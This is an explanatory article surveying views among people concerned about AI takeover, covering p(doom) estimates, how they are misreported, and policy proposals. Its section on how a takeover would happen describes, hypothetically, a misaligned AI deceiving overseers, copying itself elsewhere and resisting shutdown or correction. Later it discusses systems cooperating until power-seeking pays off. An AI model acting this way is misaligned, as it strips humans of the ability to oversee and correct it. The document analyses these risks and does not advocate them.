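# The range of views among people who worry about AI takeover, and why the extremes get the attention

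## What does it mean to worry about AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. People who take this possibility seriously include machine-learning researchers, economists, mathematicians and some staff at the companies building the most capable systems. The AI safety community consists of those whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and the organisations and online forums around them. Its members agree that the possibility of takeover deserves attention but disagree about most other things. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from a few per cent to near certainty. Some expect it within a few years, others not for decades, and their proposals range from more research to a ban on further development.

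For a long time, mostly specialists argued about AI takeover. In September 2026 the argument reached the newspapers and the US Senate, along with the jargon "p(doom)", which Harford (2026) called "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*. Much of the confusion since then comes from people using one word, and often one number, for quite different events.

### How a takeover would happen

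The worry starts with the prospect that AI will surpass human abilities. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues that each generation of AI models outperforms the last, and that although progress will level off at some point, nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below human ability. Pinker, a psychologist, objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate, since any system solves some problems well and others badly. Alexander answers that the abilities of AI models rise together from one generation to the next, so a system that keeps improving should eventually surpass people even at the things it does worst. If improvement continues far enough, the result would be what writers on the subject call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual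 task.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives several reasons to expect it to be hard. People may specify the wrong target, because any measurable proxy for what they care about (such as economic output for human welfare) tends to diverge from it when a system optimizes for the proxy. Training may also produce a system whose goals differ from the specified ones. Greater intelligence does not fix either problem, since a very capable system can in principle have any final goal. And almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources.

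Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI takeover requires no consciousness or hostility, only a conflict between the system's objectives and ours over something like energy or computing power. The stock illustration, which Singal mentions in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, is the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that ruins the world because it is good at making paperclips and indifferent to everything else. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he used to object that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us. He now counts his earlier objections among those that worried people have been able to answer for years.

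In the last step, people lose the ability to correct the system. Engineers can patch ordinary software when it misbehaves, but a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to prevent the patch, because a corrected system would no longer pursue that goal. It might deceive its overseers, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. Growiec and Prettner also describe a more gradual route, in which people hand over control. A firm that keeps slow human decision-makers loses to a competitor that does not, so each firm delegates a little more, and nobody ever decides how much control to hand over in total. They expect the loss of control to be irreversible either way, so they believe developers must get alignment right on the first critical try.

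The chain can break at any link. Progress could stall, governments could forbid the most dangerous systems, training could produce goals that are good enough, or overseers could catch a bad system in time. Growiec and Prettner are also more confident than their premises allow, because the premise that a brilliant machine *could* have any goal does not show which goals actual training methods will produce. A person's estimate of the probability of takeover is roughly the product of their confidence in each link, so small differences at each link multiply into large differences in the final estimate.

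### Outcomes that people confuse

A takeover could leave everyone alive. The result would then be permanent disempowerment, meaning that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. Extinction means that no humans remain. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction and any comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field disagree about whether disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, because some can imagine a future in which AI systems are in charge and much of what humans value survives.

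Catastrophe through human misuse is a separate risk, in which a person or government uses AI to design a pathogen or cripple a power grid, and the system does what its user asks. Growiec and Prettner leave misuse out of their model and note that the total risk is higher than their analysis implies. People who reject the takeover story often take misuse seriously. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to AI acting on its own motivations, but points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that warnings of existential risk are sincere but wrong, and that societies nonetheless spend far too little on defences against pandemics and cyberattacks.

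News coverage tends to group different AI risks together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "doom" as a catch-all, which accurately reflects how people talk. But these risks need different remedies. Tighter control over who can order dangerous biological materials helps against a terrorist using a chatbot but does much less against an AI system that its developers cannot switch off.

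### Four scales of concern

People who worry about AI takeover differ in at least four ways: how probable they think the catastrophe is, how soon they expect it, how bad they think it would be, and what they want done. Surprisingly often, someone who is extreme in one of these ways is mild in another, so the common practice of ranking worried people on a single scale from mild to extreme is inadequate.

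Growiec and Prettner are a good case. Their argument works with low probabilities of disaster, which sounds moderate. But they calculate that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay very large sums to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and that where the risk cannot fall to zero the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all, which is about as drastic as remedies get. (The result depends on the assumption that extra wealth adds less and less to well-being. If well-being can grow without limit, the promised abundance can outweigh the risk.)

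Gowers declines to defend any probability, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and adds that most people could then die. According to Axios, he has just joined OpenAI's board, which campaigners for a ban would find a timid response to such a severe forecast.

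How urgent the risk seems to someone depends as much on when they expect a catastrophe as on how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 80 per cent likely but sixty years away may see less reason to act this year than someone who thinks it is 5 per cent likely by 2030.

In *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, Dahlgren proposes replacing the single p(doom) question with five: when transformative AI will arrive, how likely a precisely described bad outcome is, whether the main danger comes from people or from the AI systems, how heavily governments should regulate, and whether companies should have to release their models openly. This would be a clear improvement, but her list omits severity, which alone can change a p(doom) estimate several-fold.

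### What p(doom) measures

A p(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people use the term differently. Growiec and Prettner take it to typically mean the probability of human extinction within this century. The survey of AI researchers that Alexander (2026) cites in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* used a broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Two estimates are comparable only if they share the same outcome, deadline and conditions, which they seldom do.

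A reported p(doom) can depend more on which outcome counts as doom than on whose estimate it is. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces an older list of Christiano's estimates, including three that a journalist could have reported as his p(doom). He gave 22 per cent to an AI takeover. He gave 20 per cent to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with nearly half of that coming from causes other than takeover, such as war. He gave 46 per cent to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

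Deadlines are misreported even more easily. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade", which means by 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but restates the claim as "by 2030" a few lines later. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) makes the same error in its headline. At a constant yearly risk, 10 per cent by 2030 would imply about 23 per cent by 2036, more than twice the minimum Hubinger stated.

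Conditions are the least visible of the three. Growiec and Prettner separate p(doom) from the probability of doom *given* that transformative AI arrives. Someone who thinks arrival this century is 50 per cent likely, and disaster 40 per cent likely if it happens, can honestly report 40 per cent if they assume arrival or 20 per cent if they don't. Dahlgren adds that speakers rarely say whether they assume today's regulations or some future slowdown.

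### One estimate, taken apart

In the comments under a survey of people attending a 2026 summit on existential risk, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing literal human extinction. Multiplying the two estimates gives a chance of just under 9 per cent that AI takes over within ten years and humans go extinct as a result.

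Greenblatt's 9 per cent figure includes any extinction that the takeover causes in the 300 years after it, so it is not the chance of extinction within ten years.

| Figure | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | AI takeover | The next ten years |
| 25% | Extinction, if a takeover happens | Up to 300 years after the takeover |
| 9% (35% × 25%) | A takeover that ends in extinction | Takeover within ten years, extinction up to 300 years later |
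| 26% (the rest of the 35%) | A takeover that some humans survive | Takeover within ten years, survival for at least 300 years after it |

So the 9 per cent is close to Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" but describes a different event. It is also not a full p(doom), because it omits takeovers after the ten years and disasters that don't involve takeover. The same beliefs give 9 per cent if doom means extinction and 35 per cent if it means loss of control. Greenblatt also defines takeover fairly strictly. Misaligned systems must seize effectively all power, and power they gain through honest trade with humans does not count. Some of the gradual handover that Growiec and Prettner describe would probably fall outside this definition.

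The 25 per cent depends on a guess about the AI systems' motives. Greenblatt thinks the main danger to surviving humans would be the systems' industrial expansion, which could destroy the conditions for life as a by-product. But sparing people would take well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a weak preference for keeping humans alive might be enough, and he puts the chance of such a preference at about 85 per cent. A reader who found the structure of the argument reasonable put that chance no higher than 10 to 15 per cent. Using his figure instead of Greenblatt's would raise the 9 per cent towards 30, with the probability of takeover unchanged. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Even with his lower extinction figure, he expects about half of the people now living to die if a takeover happens.

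In November 2026 Shlegeris also estimated a chance of maybe 20 per cent that AI misalignment would stop people from going about life normally within a year (quoted in Wennerberg 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Part of the apparent steep jump from 35 per cent over ten years, perhaps most of it, comes from the outcome being estimated, which this time included collateral damage such as major wars and the release of bioweapons.

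### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even carefully specified figures of this kind should carry no weight in policy. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful for policy, and highly misleading. They argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. They reissued the essay in September 2026, adding "(still)" before "too unreliable" in the title.

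Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the risk of extinction by AI and argue against each. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics links these rare impacts to the many small ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and governance. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that even a good forecasting record cannot show whether someone exaggerates the risk of rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

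That last argument is strongest against very small probabilities. By the essay's own scaling, a rival who never went below 10 per cent would stand out after roughly ten thousand forecasts, which is feasible for ordinary questions. But skill at predicting ordinary events such as elections may not carry over to extinction. Some worried people concede this. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with the AI safety community, searched for a trustworthy combined forecast and found none that seemed reliable.

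In the new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that audiences, especially policymakers, will assume that a validated method produced the number. They accuse nobody of intending to mislead, and Narayanan himself advises a forecasting project on AI. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, makes a similar complaint from inside the community. Members use "20 per cent" to mean something like "unlikely but far from impossible", but the public is used to rain forecasts and surgical odds, and hears an expert reporting the result of a procedure.

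The reply is that people who must decide under uncertainty cannot avoid estimating the risk. A government that leaves AI development alone is also acting on a view of the risk, usually an unstated one. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions and urgent study are justified if there is even a 1 per cent chance that technology humanity might not survive will exist within a decade. A commenter on the 2024 essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor do not stay neutral themselves. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the danger were negligible, and the commenter asked whether policies should also work if the danger is high.

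They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, and that multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous loss can justify anything. This is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. The objection is a good reason not to treat "10 per cent" as a measurement. It is much weaker against someone like Gowers, who gives no figure and still thinks the stakes warrant serious work. If a policy makes sense whether the risk is 1 per cent or 30, the exact number hardly matters. It may matter a great deal for a policy such as a halt to development, whose drawbacks are large and certain, and the estimates are weakest in such cases.

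Forecasting things that can be checked would help somewhat. Harford describes a project, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that covers AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Within a few years we will know whether the smaller events have happened, and forecasters who get them badly wrong will be less credible about the large ones.

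## Who holds which view, from mild concern to near certainty?

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from named people range from zero to above 99 per cent. Many people give no figure, and what they want done is clearer than how worried they are.

### Sceptics and low estimates

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is probably the best-known sceptic among AI researchers. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* tentatively places him among the "dismissers", people who think the risk should play no part in policy. On this account, LeCun expects AI to be so easy to control that nobody needs to intervene. Other dismissers think dangerous AI is very far off, or expect the transition to be gradual enough for society to adapt. Some accept that the problem may be large but think every proposed remedy is worse, so someone can be a dismisser without assigning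 the risk a low probability.

Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, holds an intermediate view. He thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity disappears, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, relaying Business Insider.

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator (not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan), gives the lowest possible estimate. He told the debate host Liron Shapira that his p(doom) by 2050 was "literally zero", as Shapira reports in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He thinks competition and the price of data centres will stop any single AI from taking control of the future. Yet he expects AI to start improving itself within a year, and gives a 5 per cent chance that every human body will be discarded for a silicon one by 2050,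 which many people would call doom. The economist Noah Smith's estimate is 0.1 per cent, judging by the title of another of Shapira's debates.

An estimate of a few per cent sounds mild only if it covers a long period. In September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to a second-hand report by Inc. Russia (2026). A steady 4 per cent a year would come to about 11.5 per cent over three years, so he evidently expected the yearly risk to rise.

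### From 10 per cent to one half

Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times reports in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). That week, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had posted almost the same figure for the same time frame. Hinton was calling a figure reasonable, so the two statements should not be counted as independent estimates. On remedies, he said only that "we should obviously be cautious". Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, speaks of "playing Russian roulette with humanity", which conveys alarm but shouldn't be read as a one-in-six estimate.

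Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, believes there is "at least a 10% chance" that AI could lead to human extinction, which he calls "ridiculously high". He said so in one of a series of videos that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected from current and former AI lab staff. Reuters reported on the videos in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda's figure is a minimum and has no time frame.

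In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go very badly at 25 per cent. His figure is higher than Nanda's but also covers outcomes short of extinction.

The estimates around one half are more heavily conditional. In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the result would be "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect them to do that, but thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. His definition of takeover doesn't require any deaths, but he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

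Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, is gloomier. *The Approach of the 2030s*, on Twyman's personal blog, gives Kokotajlo's view as a 30 per cent chance that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence, though this second-hand summary is weak evidence for his exact wording.

### The book and the treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares wrote the best-known statement of near certainty, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if any laboratory builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, every human being will die. International Business Times's summary of the book includes the familiar claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. The summary also lists two further arguments: the goals instilled by training won't keep controlling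 a system once it can rewrite itself, and engineers cannot inspect the plans of neural networks, which they grow rather than design.

Yudkowsky declines to state the conclusion as a percentage. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* reports that people who share his view often put their p(doom) above 95 or even 99 per cent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put his above 99 per cent. He argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, and that the safe course is not to build one.

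The book's claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. A reader who accepted the claim completely, but thought governments had an even chance of preventing anyone from building it, would have a p(doom) of 50 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be nearly certain about the danger and still campaign as though it can be prevented.

They want an international treaty that stops everyone from developing superhuman AI. Under it, governments would concentrate the most powerful AI chips where inspectors can monitor them, and outlaw research that makes such systems easier to build. Governments would also have to be willing to use force against a country that went ahead anyway.

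In July 2026 the AI Futures Project made a similar-sounding proposal with a different aim, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo and five co-authors think people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look*. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Several companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and in the open, publishing everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Kokotajlo and his co-authors want to use the extra years to solve safety problems and prepare governments.

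Both proposals need an agreement among rival powers and a way to catch cheating. But the treaty would commit governments not to build superintelligence, while the 2040 plan would have them prepare to build it. Kokotajlo conceded to Axios that his audience would probably not listen, but said it was still worth recommending what would actually be good.

### Building what one fears

Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he said developers continue because of commercial incentives and "a belief that they are in a race with other ...". By this reasoning, a cautious company that stopped would only give a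 careless one the lead. Marks hopes his own work will reduce the danger, and says many of his colleagues desperately want to slow down.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported him, as The New Indian Express reports in *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*.

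Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, finds this far too weak. He told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot", and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". He also said the companies overplay how much they face a pure coordination problem. His objection has some force, since a company can always do a little less without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive made his appeal.

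Christiano gave a different reason for joining OpenAI's board. He thinks that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion, we could significantly reduce risk". Raj quotes both statements in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano also wants to slow AI development now.

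People with similar estimates therefore choose very different careers. Nanda and Hubinger both put the risk at at least 10 per cent and work at laboratories, while Hinton accepts about the same figure and warns of the danger from outside. Whether someone stays at a laboratory seems to depend less on how large they think the risk is than on whether they believe their presence reduces it and whether they expect anyone else to stop.

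Political figures can call for drastic measures without estimating how likely a takeover is. At a conference in Washington in September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause until scientists establish safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, appeared with him and also wanted slower development, but he would cut China off from all American AI technology, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. The two positions seem hard to reconcile, because a treaty needs China's cooperation.

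### Two camps, or more?

The physicist Max Tegmark divides the AI safety community by the remedies people favour rather than by how likely they think a takeover is. His Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own company or country should therefore get there first, and they tend to prefer voluntary commitments to binding law. Camp B opposes any race and tends to favour safety standards like those for medicines, which can't be sold until independent experts approve them.

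Tegmark cites two public statements as evidence. In 2023 members of both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said reducing the risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". It did not commit signatories to a policy, unlike a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the 2025 statement, although Tegmark says he personally invited each of them.

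This shows that people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. It is weaker evidence that they form two camps. Tegmark himself reports that someone at a leading company wanted to sign in 2025 but feared the professional consequences, so a missing signature can reflect an employer's preferences. Some positions also don't fit clearly into either camp. Christiano sits on an AI company's board and wants a slowdown, and the AI Futures Project opposes a race but plans for superintelligence eventually.

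Many people also fall between the two positions. In an informal poll of 39 effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much AI safety work, 13 per cent wanted human-level AI never to be built, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now and 21 per cent would pause only after a particular event or threshold. Another 31 per cent preferred other regulation, and 5 per cent wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory. One reply objected that the poll had missed the large donors and organisations, whose views it said matter more. That is a fair criticism of such a small sample, but it concerns who has power in the community rather than how many positions its members hold.

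*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* divides people by belief instead, into "doomers", "worriers" and "dismissers". The worriers' estimates run from below 0.1 per cent to above 90, and some of their proposals contradict each other, so nearly the whole disagreement falls within the middle group. Texas Public Radio lists more factions, in which "safetyists" research and campaign while effective altruists mostly provide money, though it counts Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, among the effective altruists. Tegmark's division is the most useful of these for predicting whether someone will support a ban, but it is little help in judging how likely they think disaster is.

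### The shift of autumn 2026

Kokotajlo's group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and, in one ending, destroys humanity. At the end of 2025 the group moved its dates later. Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and named "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 the group was moving its dates earlier, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and in August it barely changed them.

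METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed very roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees claimed to be about 12 times as productive with the latest model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

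Five days later the AI Futures Project announced that all its forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its old rate. Even in their most aggressive forecast, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. Eli Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group now wants an immediate industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

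This is a large change to rest mainly on one report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

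If the true acceleration were at the bottom of METR's range and AI caused 80 per cent of it, AI would have raised the pace to only about 1.24 times the old rate. That would have surprised Greenblatt very little, since he had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI then released richer data about its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure.

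Lifland and colleagues tried several cruder extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Some used Anthropic's own figures on automation instead of METR's estimate. The evidence justifies earlier dates, but confidence in 2027 in particular looks premature.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also expected AI systems that emerged from a feedback loop to be able to overpower human civilisation very easily. The first statement is a simple extrapolation and the second depends on the loop happening, so neither is a forecast that AI will take over within a year. Cotra also called for far more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones.

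Christiano's change is easier to follow because he has given figures for years. In 2023 he spoke of "a 10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" with many or most humans dead, as Fortune reported in *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023). He gave no deadline. The 15 per cent attributed to him in September 2026 is in the middle of that range, but it covers only a three-year period and doesn't require anyone to die. Much of his apparent move towards the extreme end of the scale comes from the shorter period.

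In November he went further, saying in the first Toronto lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast he described the danger over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him at length). His September figure of 4 per cent is arguably also "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", so the podcast doesn't show that his estimate more than doubled. He did say, however, that METR's findings had changed his mind about how fast things could go.

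In his most quoted sentence, Christiano said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Antena 3 misreported this as a warning that many people will most likely die in the near future. Christiano was ranking causes of death, and the most likely cause can have a probability well below 50 per cent when there are many others. He also didn't say when the deaths would happen.

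Some of these statements are outliers even among worried people. According to Mother Jones, Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. The magazine calls the idea of an overthrow by May an outlier, and says the community's consensus puts such extreme risks a few years away. Lifland's fear that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months is also an outlier. Mowshowitz, who is very worried himself, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time*, written as thezvi, that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and thinks a loss of control that year is possible but unlikely.

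The researcher Ege Erdil's view is further from Kokotajlo's. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. They had agreed to debate their differences, but Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that they had much more in common than he expected. Both thought that even a 20 per cent chance was reason enough to want a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

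The dates in the table are those of the estimates, and some of the remedies are more recent.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Date | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | No figure; expects control to be easy | Existential catastrophe | None | Undated | No special measures |
| Prakash Narayanan | "Literally zero" | Doom, in the sense of all humans dying | 2050 | 2026 | Relies on competition between AI systems |
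| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 | Caution |
| Neel Nanda | "At least a 10% chance" | Human extinction | None | September 2026 | Works at a laboratory and warns the public |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go very badly | None | September 2025 | Slower progress across the industry |
| Paul Christiano | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | September 2026 | Stronger safety oversight |
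| Paul Christiano | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover, if developers go as fast as they can | None | November 2026 | Slow down now |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 70%, reported second-hand | Humanity does not survive the transition to superintelligence | None | Undated | Pause, then an international agreement |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | "Everyone dies" | Extinction, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None | 2025 | Treaty banning development |
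| Roman Yampolskiy | Above 99% | Existential catastrophe | None | Undated | Do not build superintelligence |

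## Why do worried people reach such different estimates?

Definitions and deadlines explain only some of the spread. In a 2023 study, two groups of forecasters used the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline, but their final estimates were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Many of the important disputes among people who worry about takeover are causal, such as what training does to a system's goals and what people would do once something went wrong.

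### What they disagree about

Estimates depend heavily on how hard people expect alignment to be. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes a system that wouldn't seek power over people in any situation from one that doesn't do so in the situations it actually encounters. He expects developers to find the stricter standard very hard to reach with training methods that give them no direct control over a system's objectives. The looser standard might not be that hard to reach, because developers can limit what a system can do, monitor it, and train strongly against any power-seeking they observe.

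Nate Soares is much more pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argues that making a system defer to people in a deep and lasting way would take a mastery of its internals that nobody is close to having. As he understands it, Christiano has suggested building a powerful system out of many weak, deferential ones. Soares doubts that the combined system would be very capable and, if it were, that it would still defer to people.

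Pessimists often cite evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who want many other things. Carlsmith thinks this is fairly weak evidence about what happens when developers are trying to prevent such a divergence. He gives some weight to the possibility that systems will just do what people train them to do. One reader of his exchange with Soares saw many worrying signs but no argument that could justify 95 per cent confidence in the pessimistic direction, and that seems right.

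Researchers also dispute the theory behind power-seeking. Several, including Soares, have published mathematical models meant to show that agents with a wide variety of goals will seek power. Thorstad raises five challenges to such results in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

People also disagree about whether early failures will give usable warning. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", in which weaker systems cause limited harm and alert people to the problem. Deployed systems might steal money or seize control of infrastructure, and people might contain them, then recall products, change the law or ban some kinds of system. He thinks nuclear accidents affected nuclear power in the United States in a similar way. But a system with long-term goals might cooperate for years after deployment because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk of being corrected.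 Optimists and pessimists would then both expect good behaviour, so seeing it would do little to settle their disagreement.

Warnings are also less useful if capabilities rise very quickly near human level. Soares expects sharp thresholds. He argues that someone who gets 90 per cent of the way to designing a working molecular machine doesn't get 90 per cent of its impact. Carlsmith replied that a technology can have a clear line between working and not working and still improve gradually, as aeroplanes did. The first ones flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years before one crossed an ocean.

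AI that automates AI research could shorten those years. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also work for firms whose plans depend on rapid progress, so it isn't obvious which group to trust. The counts should not be taken as typical of the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations.

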